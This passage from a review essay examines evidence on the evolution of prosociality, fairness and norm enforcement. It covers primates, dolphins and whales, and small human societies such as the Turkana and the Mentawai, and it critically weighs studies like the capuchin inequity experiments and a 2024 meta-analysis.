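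Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, also argue that the experiment measures something marmosets and tamarins rarely do in nature. In the wild, nearly all food transfers are from adults to their offspring or younger siblings. In most of these, the young beg and the adult tolerates the theft, often after resisting. Reports of food passing between wild adults mostly describe the dominant female stealing. Thornton and colleagues see no reason why helpers should need a new motive to provide care, when hormones and infants' signals already prompt parents to do so.

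That objection weakens the link between the experiment and wild childcare, but it doesn't explain why marmosets pull food towards others in captivity and macaques do not. Marmosets also don't seem to share food to impress others. The Los Angeles Times' *These monkeys surprised scientists by sharing even more* (2018) describes an experiment in which they shared more food with infants when no other group member was watching.

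Evidence from other species partly supports the hypothesis. The magpie study reports unrequested giving in a cooperatively breeding bird from a separate lineage, but it covers only one species. Bonobo mothers raise their young without regular helpers, and *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* (2022) reports no giving by adults in the same kind of group test. A rival hypothesis is that selection against aggression made animals more tolerant, and that giving is a by-product. Tolerance explained giving poorly in Burkart and colleagues' comparison, but *Prosociality in a despotic society* (2023) describes both hypotheses as having empirical support.

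Humans do not fit the cooperative-breeding pattern neatly. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports that, averaged across many cultures, people other than the mother provide about half of childcare after early infancy. This is far more than in any other ape. But many human helpers have children of their own, whereas marmoset helpers usually do not breed. Biologists often use the term communal breeding when helpers also have young of their own. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* notes that researchers have called humans both cooperative and communal breeders, and that many dispute whether either label fits.

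Human childcare also varies. In *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving*, Tanaka, Jang and colleagues (2026) compare the !Xun of southern Africa, whom earlier researchers described as keeping children close to their mothers, with the Baka of central Africa, who are known for sharing care. They object to classifying whole societies as one type or the other. If human childcare is this flexible, the way people raise children today may not show how our ancestors raised theirs when the urge to give evolved.

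### Cucumber and grapes

People's idea of fairness includes both giving food away and objecting when someone else gets more for the same work. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys also object to such unequal rewards. Their experiment became famous through a video of a monkey throwing cucumber at a researcher.

Two capuchins sat side by side and took turns handing a small rock back to the experimenter for food. When both received cucumber, they usually cooperated. When the partner received a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the monkey still getting cucumber refused more often to return the rock or eat its reward. It also refused more often when the partner got a grape without doing anything. Brosnan and de Waal concluded that the monkeys were averse to inequity.

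A control in the experiment made this conclusion doubtful. When the experimenter put the grape into an empty cage next to the monkey, the monkeys also refused more often. They may have wanted the grape they could see, whether or not another monkey got it. The sample was also only five monkeys, all female.

Later studies reported inequity aversion in some chimpanzees, macaques, crows and other animals, but many others found none. For *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) requested the original trial-by-trial data from 30 publications to analyze them together. They received 23 datasets, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In all the studies, an animal could accept or refuse a reward while a partner received something. In most, the animals exchanged tokens for food.

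Ritov and colleagues modelled the probability *p* that an animal refuses in a given trial as

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *βx*,

where *x* is 1 if the partner gets a better deal and 0 if it does not. The number *a* sets how often animals refuse anyway, and *β* measures how much they react to the inequality. Both could vary between species, studies and individual animals, so that a few very sensitive animals could not pass for a general effect.

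| Comparison | Animals | Estimated *β* (95% interval) | What it means for the odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gets a better deal, compared with all other conditions | 302 | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | About 29% higher, but possibly no effect |
| A better reward is on display, whoever gets it, compared with none on display | 302 | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | About 67% higher |
| Partner gets a better deal, compared with a better reward merely on display | 244 | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | No difference |

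The first row is the main test, which Ritov and colleagues registered before collecting the data. It found no significant effect (*p* = 0.09), and neither did separate tests on chimpanzees, on capuchins or on the species that earlier studies had reported to be averse to inequity. The last row, which is more informative, shows that when a better reward was in view anyway, it made no difference whether a partner received it. People tested with equivalent procedures do react to what the partner gets, beyond any disappointment about the reward.

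The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its estimates support. The main estimate is positive, and its interval includes a modest effect. For capuchins, with only 43 animals, the interval runs from a 25% reduction in the odds of refusal to more than a doubling. Averaging over many species could also hide an effect in one. Seven of the 30 eligible studies are missing, though only one of those seven had reported inequity aversion.

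Ritov and colleagues excluded some of the more promising evidence. Dog studies often report inequity aversion, but they usually count how many commands the dog obeys before it stops, so they did not fit a model of single refusals. Ritov and colleagues also left out experiments in which two animals work together, although the supposed purpose of a sense of fairness is to protect cooperation. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* (Oberliessen and Kalenscher, 2019) lists several positive results from another type of study, in which an animal chooses between equal and unequal rewards, including some in rats and capuchins.

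The evidence also gives little reason to think that giving and fairness evolve together. Marmosets are among the most generous monkeys, but *Different Responses to Reward Comparisons by Three Primate Species* found no inequity aversion in the ten it tested, although another study of six marmosets did find it. Both samples are too small to settle the matter, but inequity aversion is at least much harder to detect in marmosets than giving.

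### A protest at the experimenter

If the animals are not comparing themselves with a partner, they may be disappointed in the food or in the person who hands it out. An ape that has often worked with people might expect them to treat it well. When the experimenter holds a grape but offers a carrot, the ape has reason to be annoyed even if no other ape is present.

Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested this social disappointment hypothesis in 2017 with nine chimpanzees. The subject always received the less preferred food, and the better food always went to the next room. The experiment varied whether a person or a machine distributed the food and whether a partner was in the next room to receive it. If chimpanzees are averse to inequity, they should refuse food more often when there is a partner. If they are disappointed about the food, they should refuse it equally often in all four conditions.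 If they are disappointed in the person, they should refuse it more often when a person distributes it.

The chimpanzees refused food more often when it came from a person, and a partner's presence made no difference. A later study of long-tailed macaques had a similar result.

Oberliessen and Kalenscher doubt that this settles the question. To be disappointed in the experimenter, a chimpanzee must realise that the experimenter could have given it something better, which is hardly simpler than comparing two rewards. They also think the chimpanzee may feel unfairly treated and blame the experimenter instead of its partner. They would like experiments in which two animals negotiate over the food without a human.

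Their second point is reasonable, but feeling badly treated is not the same as being averse to inequity. A customer can be angry about a bad meal without knowing what was served at the next table. The chimpanzee experiment is evidence that chimpanzees have expectations about how a familiar partner should behave, but not that they compare their own share with another's.

### The bonobo exception

Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, repeated two of these experiments with six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. In the first, a bonobo exchanged a plastic tube for carrot or apple while its partner received either the same food or a grape. Both kinds of food were visible throughout. The bonobos refused in only 57 of 1,138 trials, but they refused more often when the partner received the better food. They were then analysed together with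 five bonobos from an earlier experiment with the same design. Two animals had taken part in both experiments, so the combined data covered nine. In these data, the odds of exchanging the tube were 3.25 times as high when the rewards were equal as when they were unequal.

The second experiment repeated the test with people and machines. The bonobos refused most often when a machine distributed the food and a partner got the better share. Inequity aversion predicts this, and disappointment in a person cannot explain it. But when a person distributed the food, having a partner did not increase refusals. It should have if bonobos are averse to inequity, and the bonobos in the first experiment had reacted to a person's unequal treatment. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this. The result that best supports inequity aversion comes from the machine condition,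 in which only three bonobos took part.

The two papers draw different conclusions from some of the same data. Ritov and colleagues counted the earlier experiment with five bonobos as a study that found no inequity aversion, because the original researchers had analysed bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans together. Radovanović and colleagues analysed the bonobos alone and found a strong effect. The papers do not strictly contradict each other, because Ritov and colleagues estimated an average effect across 18 species, and bonobos could be an exception.

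Part of the difference may be statistical. The main bonobo analysis allowed some animals to refuse more often than others, but it assumed that all of them react equally strongly to inequality. If one or two reacted much more than the rest, the analysis would overstate the certainty of the result for bonobos as a species. The result held when Radovanović and colleagues left out any single pair, but each bonobo belonged to several pairs, so this check never removed all of one animal's data. Inequity aversion in bonobos is therefore a serious possibility that researchers need to test on more animals, and the evidence for it in other primates is weak.

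### From parental care to rules for the group

Van Schaik and colleagues include the disappointed chimpanzee in their account of morality's origins. They argue that obligations began between parents and offspring, spread to bonds between adults, and only rarely turned into rules for a whole group. Burkart and van Schaik worked on both this account and the study of 15 species, so the two are not independent.

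Parents need an urge to help that doesn't depend on being asked. A bird away looking for food cannot hear its chicks, but it has to come back and feed them. Parents and young also disagree about how much care is due. Young primates throw tantrums when their mothers wean them, which van Schaik and colleagues take as a sign that the infant expects a certain standard of care. In experiments, adult marmosets readily shared food that the young could not get out of a puzzle by themselves, but stopped sharing the same food when it was easy to reach. Once the young reached a certain age, adults refused them even though the young kept begging.

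These experiments show that adults adjust their help to what the young need, which they could do without judging anyone.

In the second step, the mechanisms of parental care evolved to support bonds between adults as well, first among relatives and then among non-relatives. The evidence is mainly hormonal. Touch triggers the release of oxytocin, which is involved in both parental care and adult bonds. Among six species of African mole-rat, the social ones have higher oxytocin levels than the solitary ones. In primates, grooming is the most important form of touch.

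If this is right, grooming should prompt an animal to return a favour more reliably than other kinds of help do. Van Schaik and colleagues reviewed studies of reciprocity in primates and found it in about 73% of those that involved grooming, compared with 38% of those in which animals exchanged tokens. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17). The grooming studies were observations of animals in their groups, while the token studies were experiments with unfamiliar tasks, which could explain the gap without any special role for touch.

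Bonds also require each partner to monitor the other. Van Schaik and colleagues argue that in the cucumber protests, the capuchin or chimpanzee reacts to the experimenter as it would to a friend who has failed to return a favour. This interpretation fits the experiment with machines well. It also implies that one of the best-known demonstrations of animal fairness is really about loyalty within a pair.

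Primates seldom take the third step, from pairs to groups. They do seem able to follow how others treat each other. In one experiment, researchers played baboons a recording in which a low-ranking female gave a friendly grunt and a higher-ranking female then gave a submissive shriek, the reverse of what their ranks would predict. The listeners looked towards the loudspeaker for longer, as if surprised. But apart from the protests against infanticide, van Schaik and colleagues know of very few cases in which bystanders object to what others do. They have found no reports of a group reacting when a female abuses another's infant, or when an animal fails to help a friend that has just groomed it.

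Chimpanzees that break up fights are the best-known possible exception. In a comparison of several groups, chimpanzees were most likely to intervene when a fight might otherwise escalate and when the group was unstable, for instance after newcomers had joined. Those that intervened were usually high-ranking males or old females, though males of all ranks and ages tended to take part more.

The timing suggests that the interventions help to keep the peace. But an arbiter may be protecting its own position, since high-ranking males have a lot to lose when a group is unstable, and van Schaik and colleagues suggest that females may prefer males that intervene. The interventions also don't show that the group has a rule against fighting. If it did, one would expect bystanders in general to react to the aggressor, but here a few individuals stop the fight.

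Reputation could make it worthwhile to uphold a rule, but the evidence that primates care about being watched is mixed. Captive chimpanzees share no more food when others can see them, and marmosets shared less in the experiment on infants. Male vervet monkeys, however, were kinder to an infant when its mother could see them but could not intervene. This could be a way to win over the mother, which would not require a reputation in the wider group.

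Van Schaik and colleagues expect shared rules mainly where the whole group depends on a joint task and where intervening takes little effort or risk, or improves an animal's reputation. They cite unpublished work on cooperative breeders, a natural place to look for such rules, which found that newcomers to a group care for infants about as much as the infants' relatives do. But we don't know whether other group members would punish a newcomer that refused. Each newcomer may be helping out of habit, for its own benefit, rather than following a rule that the group enforces.

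### Bonobos and their neighbours

Chimpanzees patrol the borders of their territory and sometimes kill their neighbours, while cooperating closely within their own group. Many researchers have suspected that this aggression and cooperation are linked. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) trace the idea to Darwin in *Parochial Altruism*. In its modern form, it holds that human generosity towards the group and aggression towards outsiders evolved together.

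Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, but their groups often meet peacefully. Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck followed two neighbouring groups for two years in the Kokolopori Bonobo Reserve in Congo. Science News Explores' *Bonobos cooperate across social groups* reports that bonobos commonly groom members of other groups and share food with them, even without a clear benefit. Some have adopted infants from other groups.

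Bonobos alone are enough to refute the claim that cooperation within a group requires hostility towards outsiders. They do not refute the weaker claim that war made early humans more loyal to one another, because bonobo society may have evolved differently. The two groups also lived side by side and met repeatedly, so they were not strangers. Peace between them could rest on the same personal bonds that hold a single group together, which would be much harder to extend to thousands of individuals who never meet.

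## Dolphins and whales: alliances, clans and shared care

Dolphins and whales evolved their complex societies separately from primates, so any moral-seeming trait the two groups share probably arose by convergent evolution. The two cases are not fully independent, because all mammals inherited maternal care and the hormones that regulate it.

The main difficulty is that researchers can rarely experiment on these animals. Most of the evidence comes from watching them from boats or, more recently, with drones.

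### Three levels of alliance in Shark Bay

Male bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay compete over females that are ready to mate. Pairs and trios of males herd a female and use aggression to keep her with them for a few hours to several weeks, in what researchers call a consortship. Rival males may try to steal her, and these contests draw in the larger alliances.

| Level | Size | What the males do together | How long it lasts |
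|---|---|---|---|
| First-order alliance | 2–3 males | Herd one female | Some males keep the same partners, while others change them within a season |
| Second-order alliance, or team | 4–14 males | Steal females from other teams and defend their own | Often decades |
| Third-order alliance | Two or more teams | Support each other in some contests | Shifts over time |

Males almost always choose their herding partners from their own team. According to Connor and colleagues, teams form when males are in their early to mid teens. Members are usually close in age and spent time together as juveniles. Adults rarely join or leave, so a team shrinks as its members die.

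Team mates are mostly unrelated, so kinship cannot explain most of the help they give each other, some of which is dangerous. *Cooperation-based concept formation in male bottlenose dolphins* (King, Connor and colleagues, 2021) mentions a male that was maimed in a fight over a female. It also reports that pairs and trios have often kept a female only because team mates defended them, with no obvious benefit to the defenders.

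Alliances between teams are less dependable, since allied teams also compete for the same females. *Inter-group alliance dynamics in Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins* (2023) reports that these ties change over the years and depend on friendly contact. Such alliances are unusual; male chimpanzees, for example, form alliances only within their own community. The dolphins have no territories to defend, and the ranges of different teams overlap.

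Many accounts of human evolution link alliances between groups to lasting bonds between mates and to care by fathers. Shark Bay's dolphins have neither, so Connor and colleagues conclude that such alliances can evolve without them. But this evidence comes from one population. *Male alliance behaviour and mating access varies with habitat* (Connor, Cioffi and colleagues, 2017) reports that bottlenose dolphins elsewhere range from having no male alliances to forming simple pairs, so a large brain and a social life are evidently not enough to produce Shark Bay's system.

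Loyalty among the males also harms the females. Most of us would admire a man who risks injury for an unrelated friend, but not if the two were holding a woman captive.

### What a male gains from his ties

Connor and colleagues tested whether well-connected males have more access to females, using records from 2001 to 2006. They measured the bond between two males by how often observers saw them together, leaving out feeding groups and days when males were herding a female. They added up each male's bonds within his team and scaled the totals so that the best-connected male in each team scored 1.

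Among 102 males in 12 teams, those with higher scores spent more of their days with a female and kept individual females for longer. In the fitted model, the longest consortship of a male who scored 1 was about 2.8 times as long as that of a male who scored 0. Bonds outside the team had a separate effect on how long a male kept a female, though they did not significantly change how often he was with one. The best-connected males kept a female about 1.9 times as long as males with no outside ties. Allies from other teams may help to prevent thefts of females when a male's own teammates are far away.

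The size of the alliance made no significant difference at either level. In this society, strong relationships seem to matter more than numbers.

Time with a female is only an indirect measure of how many young a male fathers, and observers cannot tell how partners share matings. However, earlier research on the same population found that males with stronger and more even bonds in their team fathered more young. This does not establish that the bonds are the cause, because a strong, healthy male might be both a popular ally and good at guarding a female. Nobody has tested this by experimentally changing the bonds between wild dolphins.

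### An experiment with whistles

Each bottlenose dolphin has a signature whistle, a learned call that identifies it much as a name does. King and colleagues used these whistles to find out how males classify their allies. They studied 14 males, aged 28 to 40, from three teams allied with each other. Many of the males had known each other since they were calves, so familiarity alone could not distinguish team mates from other allies.

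When a male was 100 to 150 metres from their boat, the researchers played him the whistle of an absent ally through an underwater speaker and filmed him with a drone. Half of the 40 playbacks used a teammate's whistle, and half used a whistle from an allied team. If males respond most to their usual companions, the time two males spend together should predict the response. If they respond most to herding partners, the number of consortships the two have shared should predict it. If they respond to every male who reliably backs them in fights, they should respond strongly to the whole team.

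The males responded to all 20 whistles from team mates and to 15 of the 20 from other allies. They responded to team mates for about a minute longer and came about 20 metres closer to the loudspeaker. Neither companionship nor shared consortships predicted how strongly they reacted. Team mates' whistles do not sound alike, so the males were not just recognising a shared call.

King and colleagues conclude that the dolphins have a concept of their team, based on experience of who cooperates. The experiment did not test whether dolphins reward their most consistent helpers, though press reports of such results can suggest that they do. The researchers had no measure of how much each male had helped another in fights, and they treated every team mate as a consistent helper. The results would fit direct reciprocity, but they would also fit pseudo-reciprocity, since every male benefits from a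 strong team.

The experiment also does not rule out an effect of friendship. The estimated response to a constant companion ranged from about 80 seconds shorter to 60 seconds longer than the response to a male never seen with the subject. Turning towards a whistle also takes little effort, and males might be choosier about whom they would fight for. The evidence for reciprocity is therefore weaker than in starlings or vampire bats.

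### Sperm whale units and clans

Sperm whales live in larger societies centred on females. Females and young live together in warmer seas, while adult males spend most of their time alone, often in cold waters. *Integrating cultural dimensions in sperm whale conservation* (2025) describes three levels of this society. A female belongs to a lasting social unit, in which she has stable bonds with an average of 11 other whales. Units join others for hours or days, but only within their clan, which is the largest level.

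Researchers identify clans by their codas, short patterns of 3 to 20 clicks that whales exchange when they socialise. Whales learn their codas from others, and clans differ in which patterns they use most. Two clans can live within 50 km of each other without mixing socially.

A clan is much larger than a unit, but its size is hard to estimate. Dozens of units, each with about a dozen whales, use the waters off the Caribbean island of Dominica. That would be several hundred whales, though they may not all belong to one clan, and a clan may extend well beyond one island.

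Codas indicate clan membership, as scent indicates membership of an ant colony, but whale clans are known only to keep apart, not to fight. Sharing a dialect does not show that thousands of whales cooperate. The best evidence of help that burdens the helper comes from within units. *Kinship influences sperm whale social organization* (2018) found that kinship affects which whales associate within a unit, but generally not which units associate with each other.

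Shared care is the clearest form of this help. While a mother dives for food, other whales stay near the surface with her calf. Mongabay's *Family and friends help sperm whale mother and newborn during birth* (2026) reports that both relatives and non-relatives do this, and that females in some units also nurse each other's calves. Shared care is also common where nearly all the whales are family. *Kin relationships in cultural species of the marine realm* (2021) describes a group off Mauritius in which females often cared for others' calves and all but one of the whales tested shared the same maternally inherited DNA.

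### A birth off Dominica

On 8 July 2023, researchers from Project CETI, which studies sperm whale communication, filmed a birth off Dominica. They published two papers on it in March 2026. No other whale or dolphin birth in the wild has been recorded in as much detail.

Aluma, Baron and colleagues (2026) report in *Description of a collaborative sperm whale birth* that all 11 members of the unit were present. The mother, whom researchers call Rounder, delivered the calf 34 minutes after its tail appeared, while other females repeatedly dived beneath her. Within a minute of the birth, the others began to push the newborn to the surface and lift it on their heads and bodies, and they did so on and off for the next three hours.

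The calf probably needed the help, because newborn sperm whales tend to sink and this one's tail flukes were still folded. A year later, researchers saw it alive with two other young whales from the unit.

The adults also guarded the calf. About 14 minutes after the birth, pilot whales began approaching in waves of 10 to 30. At least one adult female always stayed between them and the calf. When the pilot whales came very near, the females escorting the calf opened their jaws and jerked their heads at them, and one pilot whale rammed the closest female. It is unclear how dangerous the pilot whales were, since nobody has recorded them killing a sperm whale.

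The second paper, *Cooperation by non-kin during birth underpins sperm whale social complexity* (Maalouf, DelPreto and colleagues, 2026), focuses on which whales helped, using computer vision to track the whales in the drone footage. The unit contains two matrilineal families that have usually fed apart. All the whales in both families turned towards the newborn and took turns lifting it.

The helpers described as non-relatives may be distant relatives of the calf, because Aluma and colleagues say that the two families probably share a distant ancestor. But distant kinship counts for little under Hamilton's rule, and the whales may have helped for other reasons. They may benefit from living in a larger group (group augmentation), or may need help with their own calves later. We cannot tell from one birth which of these explains the behaviour.

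It also cannot show that the helpers saved the calf. Every published account of a sperm whale birth describes several whales present, so there are no solitary births to compare it with.

Aluma and colleagues suggest that this kind of assistance is ancient. Observers have seen groups lift newborns in four species of toothed whale, whose last common ancestor lived more than 34 million years ago. If the behaviour evolved only once, it must be at least that old. But scientists have described wild births in only nine of the 93 species of whales and dolphins, and Aluma and colleagues accept that group lifting may have evolved several times. Repeated evolution would be better evidence that social life favours such help. *Commentary on the Adaptive Significance of Sociality Around Parturition Events* (2024) describes apparently supportive behaviour around births in a range of social mammals, not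 only whales and primates.

The one male present, Rounder's 15-year-old half-brother Allan, was the least involved, according to Mongabay. Adult females in his unit had largely stopped associating with him years earlier. His isolation began when he was eight, after his sister was born. Females usually withdraw from a young male after his mother has another calf, so the trigger seems to be the birth rather than anything the male has done, such as failing to help. In another unit, a young male in the same position had even helped to babysit his new sibling.

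### Killer whale grandmothers

Resident killer whales, which eat fish and live off the Pacific coast of North America, stay with their mothers for life. Females stop breeding in their late 30s or early 40s but can live for decades longer. Of the females that reach age 10, 64% survive to 45, and those survivors live almost 16 more years on average. Natural selection should not favour such long lives after breeding unless old females help their relatives.

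Nattrass, Croft and colleagues (2019), in *Postreproductive killer whale grandmothers improve the survival of their grandoffspring*, tested this with about 40 years of records from two populations. They had 378 whales whose maternal grandmothers they could identify. Their model compares the risk of death for a whale whose grandmother died within the past two years with the risk for a whale of the same age whose grandmother is alive. In simplified form, the first whale's risk is higher by a factor of

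exp(4.3 + 0.4*P* − 2.8*S*),

where *P* is 1 if the grandmother was past breeding when she died and 0 if she was not, and *S* is an index of the supply of Chinook salmon, set to 1 for the average in 1979–1982. With *S* at 1, losing a grandmother who could still breed multiplies the risk by 4.5. Losing one who was past breeding multiplies it by 6.7. A grandmother without a calf of her own may have more time and food to spare for others.

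In the model, grandmothers appear to matter most when salmon are scarce. Their effect disappears once the salmon index rises to about 1.5, or 1.7 for grandmothers past breeding. This pattern is uncertain because the interval for the salmon effect (−6.5 to 1.5) includes zero.

Nattrass and colleagues name sharing food and knowing where to find salmon as two likely ways grandmothers help. Their records of births and deaths do not show which of these matters, or rule out a disease that kills a grandmother and then her grandchildren. They did allow for the deaths of mothers, which are especially dangerous for sons. If grandmothers were relieving their daughters of work in general, the daughters might be expected to have calves more often, but they did not.

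Kin selection easily explains this help, since a grandmother is related to her daughter's calf by about 0.25. But benefits to relatives do not always lead to long lives after females stop breeding. *Lack of intergenerational reproductive conflict, rather than lack of inclusive fitness benefits* (2023) lists only four whale species in which this is well established. Long-finned pilot whales are not among them, which the study attributes to a lack of conflict between generations over breeding rather than a lack of relatives to help.

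### Humpbacks that interrupt killer whales

Other killer whales eat mammals, and humpback whales sometimes interrupt their hunts. These interventions have attracted attention because the prey is usually another species. In *Humpback whales interfering when mammal-eating killer whales attack other species*, Pitman, Deecke and colleagues (2016) collected 115 encounters between humpbacks and killer whales that at least 54 observers recorded between 1951 and 2012.

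In 56 of these encounters, killer whales were attacking prey that observers could identify. Only 11% of the victims were humpbacks. The rest belonged to ten other species, including sea lions, seals, gray whales and an ocean sunfish. In at least 31 of the 56, humpbacks chased the killer whales, bellowed at them or slashed with their tails and flippers. Some had come from more than a kilometre away, and some stayed for hours.

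The humpbacks usually did not save victims of other species. Killer whales made a kill in 36 of the 44 such attacks with a known outcome. In the seven attacks on humpbacks with a known outcome, every victim survived. That could mean humpbacks defend their own kind better, but a humpback is also much harder to kill than a seal.

Pitman and colleagues propose an explanation that does not require humpbacks to care about seals. Killer whales prey on young humpbacks but pose little danger to healthy adults, which have flippers up to five metres long, often covered with sharp barnacles. An adult therefore risks little by driving killer whales away from a calf, and the calf benefits, so kin selection or reciprocity could favour this defence. If humpbacks respond to the calls of attacking killer whales, they will often set out before they can tell what the victim is, and other species will benefit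 by accident.

This is a better explanation of why humpbacks approach than of why they stay. They often stay for a long time even when the victim is a sea lion, and Pitman and colleagues found no apparent benefit in doing so. Perhaps helping another species by mistake does so little harm to an adult humpback that selection has not favoured a more discriminating response. Cetaceans also direct care where it can do no good. *First Report of Epimeletic and Acoustic Behavior in Mediterranean Common Bottlenose Dolphins* (2022) notes that most reports of caregiving in whales and dolphins involve an adult, usually female, supporting a dead calf.

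The observations are also open to dispute. In one case, humpbacks repeatedly slapped their tails near a sea lion that killer whales had attacked. Pitman reviewed the video and concluded that the humpbacks were swatting when the killer whales came close. Four co-authors watched the same video and thought the humpbacks were trying to hit the sea lion.

### No tests of fairness or punishment

A few experiments have studied helping in captive dolphins. In *Spontaneous prosocial choice by captive bottlenose dolphins*, dolphins could choose between a water shower for themselves alone and one for themselves and a partner. They preferred to include the partner. But they got a shower either way, so this was an easier test than the one marmosets passed.

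*Prosocial Predictions by Bottlenose Dolphins* tested what dolphins expect of others. The dolphins watched cartoons in which one oval helped or caressed a struggling oval and another hindered or hit it. When the helper and the hinderer later moved off in opposite directions, the dolphins' head turns showed that they expected the struggling oval to follow the helper. An animal that can predict this could in principle keep track of who treats others well, though it might still do nothing about those who treat others badly.

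No published experiments appear to have tested whether dolphins or whales object to unequal rewards or punish cheats. Fairness tests should be possible in captivity. King, Guarino and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that bottlenose dolphins can communicate with vocal signals*, trained two pairs of dolphins to press separate buttons at the same time, and the pairs succeeded more often when they whistled first. Researchers could give one partner a better fish and see whether the other stops cooperating. The lack of experiments does not show that these animals lack a sense of fairness or never punish cheats.

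Observation alone is unlikely to settle whether dolphins and whales enforce norms. Suppose that a male dolphin fails to defend a teammate's female and his teammates later chase him away. They might be punishing him for breaking a rule, but they might also see him as a rival or have found a better partner. To conclude that they enforce a norm, researchers would need to know that the failure caused the chase, that males who lost nothing by it joined in, and that they would treat any other member the same way. Researchers have stopped cichlids from helping, which no one can do with a wild whale. Playbacks might allow something similar in dolphins, for example by making it seem that an ally was nearby during a fight and did not come.

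## Small human societies: sanctions without a state

People can explain why they beat a coward or fined a thief, so anthropologists can study how a group enforces its norms far more directly than biologists can by watching dolphins. Small societies with no police or courts of their own are especially informative because their members have to keep selfishness in check themselves. Researchers disagree about who enforces the norms. It may be the whole group acting together, bystanders whom the offence did not harm, or only the victim and the victim's family.

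### Foragers who restrain would-be rulers

Chimpanzees and other great apes compete constantly for rank. By contrast, most known hunter-gatherers have weak leaders who mainly help the group to reach agreement, according to *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, a modelling paper on coalitions. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foragers are no less ambitious than other people, but that those who would otherwise be subordinates form a coalition of nearly the whole group against anyone who tries to dominate it. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* explains that, on this account, equality is an equilibrium in which the power of others holds each person's competitive instincts in check.

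The coalition first criticises or mocks a boastful hunter or a bossy leader. If that fails, its members ignore his orders, shun him or drive him out, and as a last resort they kill him. An execution could start a feud with the dead man's family, so some groups leave the killing to his close relatives.

Boehm and the primatologist Richard Wrangham think that such punishment, repeated over many generations, shaped human nature, including the moral emotions. A man who felt shame and restrained himself would have been less likely to be expelled or killed. The foragers Boehm describes use force to prevent inequality, unlike honeybees that police each other.

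Boehm's evidence comes from ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living with a people. For his 2012 book *Moral Origins*, he coded the records of 50 foraging societies that he judged similar to those of the late Ice Age, and nearly half of them contained reports of executions by the group. But such records are selective. An anthropologist who spends a year with a band of 30 people will probably never see a killing and has to rely on stories about past ones. If a record lacks executions, there may have been none, a colonial government may have suppressed them, or the anthropologist may not have asked. Even a reliable report that a group killed a bully does not show that fear of being killed keeps other members modest.

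### Turkana cattle raids

The Turkana of northern Kenya are herders without a central government of their own. They number about a million, and their men periodically raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) studied 88 of these raids. A raiding party typically had several hundred warriors, most of whom were not related and did not see each other in daily life.

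A warrior has about a 1% chance of dying on a raid (Mathew 2017, *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*). At that rate, a man who went on 20 raids would have an 18% chance of dying. Each man would be safer if he hung back while the others fought, and some men do desert or show cowardice.

Men of the offender's age group then deal with him. An age group consists of men born within four to seven years of each other, who herd, raid and attend gatherings together. They may beat and fine a coward. Handley and Mathew (2020) add that he may also be less likely to get help when he needs it.

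The Turkana also have rules about how these beatings are carried out. Mathew asked Turkana adults to judge imaginary warriors. They disapproved of a warrior who ignored cowardice, but disapproved more of one who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They were also more likely to object if a man punished a coward without consulting anyone, or if he did not belong to the group responsible for punishing. Mathew concludes that collective punishment shares the burden of punishing and also makes it legitimate in the eyes of the Turkana, because the group has agreed to it.

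These answers are about imaginary people, and Mathew heard of no real case of anyone directly punishing a man for failing to punish. The evidence on the raids is also limited. Mathew collected it over 9.5 months between 2008 and 2010 from nomadic men recruited in a market town, because the surrounding settlements were too dangerous (*Supporting Information*). The Turkana punish cowards, but nobody has stopped the punishment to see whether fewer men then fight.

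Among peoples other than the Turkana, raiding often works without punishment. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that in most small-scale warfare, men join surprise raids voluntarily and often drop out beforehand. A few enthusiasts do much of the fighting, and successful raiders gain status or valuables. Punishment may matter more when a raid needs hundreds of men, but comparing the Turkana with other peoples cannot isolate the effect of raid size.

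A Turkana warrior who risks his life for men he barely knows is also helping them kill neighbours and take their cattle. By preventing cowardice, the sanctions make the raiding party more dangerous to its victims.

### Guala's doubts about individual punishment

Many players in laboratory games pay to fine cheats they will never meet again. Supporters of a theory called strong reciprocity take this as evidence that people are disposed to punish cheats at their own expense, and that this disposition sustains human cooperation. The philosopher Francesco Guala challenged the second claim in a 2012 article, *Reciprocity: Weak or strong?* He accepted that such punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory, but found little evidence in ethnographies or the history of shared resources that cooperation elsewhere depends on individuals who punish at their own expense.

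Guala argued that real communities usually find less burdensome ways to punish. People can gossip about an offender or stop cooperating with him, at little loss to themselves. When they do use force, they tend to agree on it first, so no individual has to face the offender's anger alone. Laboratory games remove most of these options because the players are anonymous and punish each other with fines.

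Evidence from the Turkana partly supports him. Their punishment is severe, but it is collective, and they disapprove of a man who punishes on his own initiative. They are therefore good evidence that groups without a state punish free riders, but poor evidence that individuals enforce moral rules alone, as they do in laboratory experiments. Raihani and Bshary suggest another advantage of acting together. They expect people who think a punisher is competing with them to respond badly and retaliate to protect their status. Collective punishment reduces this risk because a beating by agreed representatives of the group is harder to mistake for a rival's attack.

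Sanctions that are easy to impose may not be very effective, though. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi*, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner found that the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana, who traditionally lived by foraging, often responded to offences with gossip and other verbal sanctions, but these seemed to have limited effect.

### Paying for a stolen pig

Singh and Garfield (2022) studied the Mentawai in the interior of Siberut Island, off the coast of Sumatra, who grow sago palms, raise pigs and belong to clans traced through the male line. After a theft, an act of adultery or suspected sorcery, the victim can demand a payment called *tulou*. According to a common saying, the payment for property is double its value, half as a replacement and half as a penalty. People pay in goods such as pigs, fruit trees and cooking pans. They pay more if the offender hid the act or has offended before.

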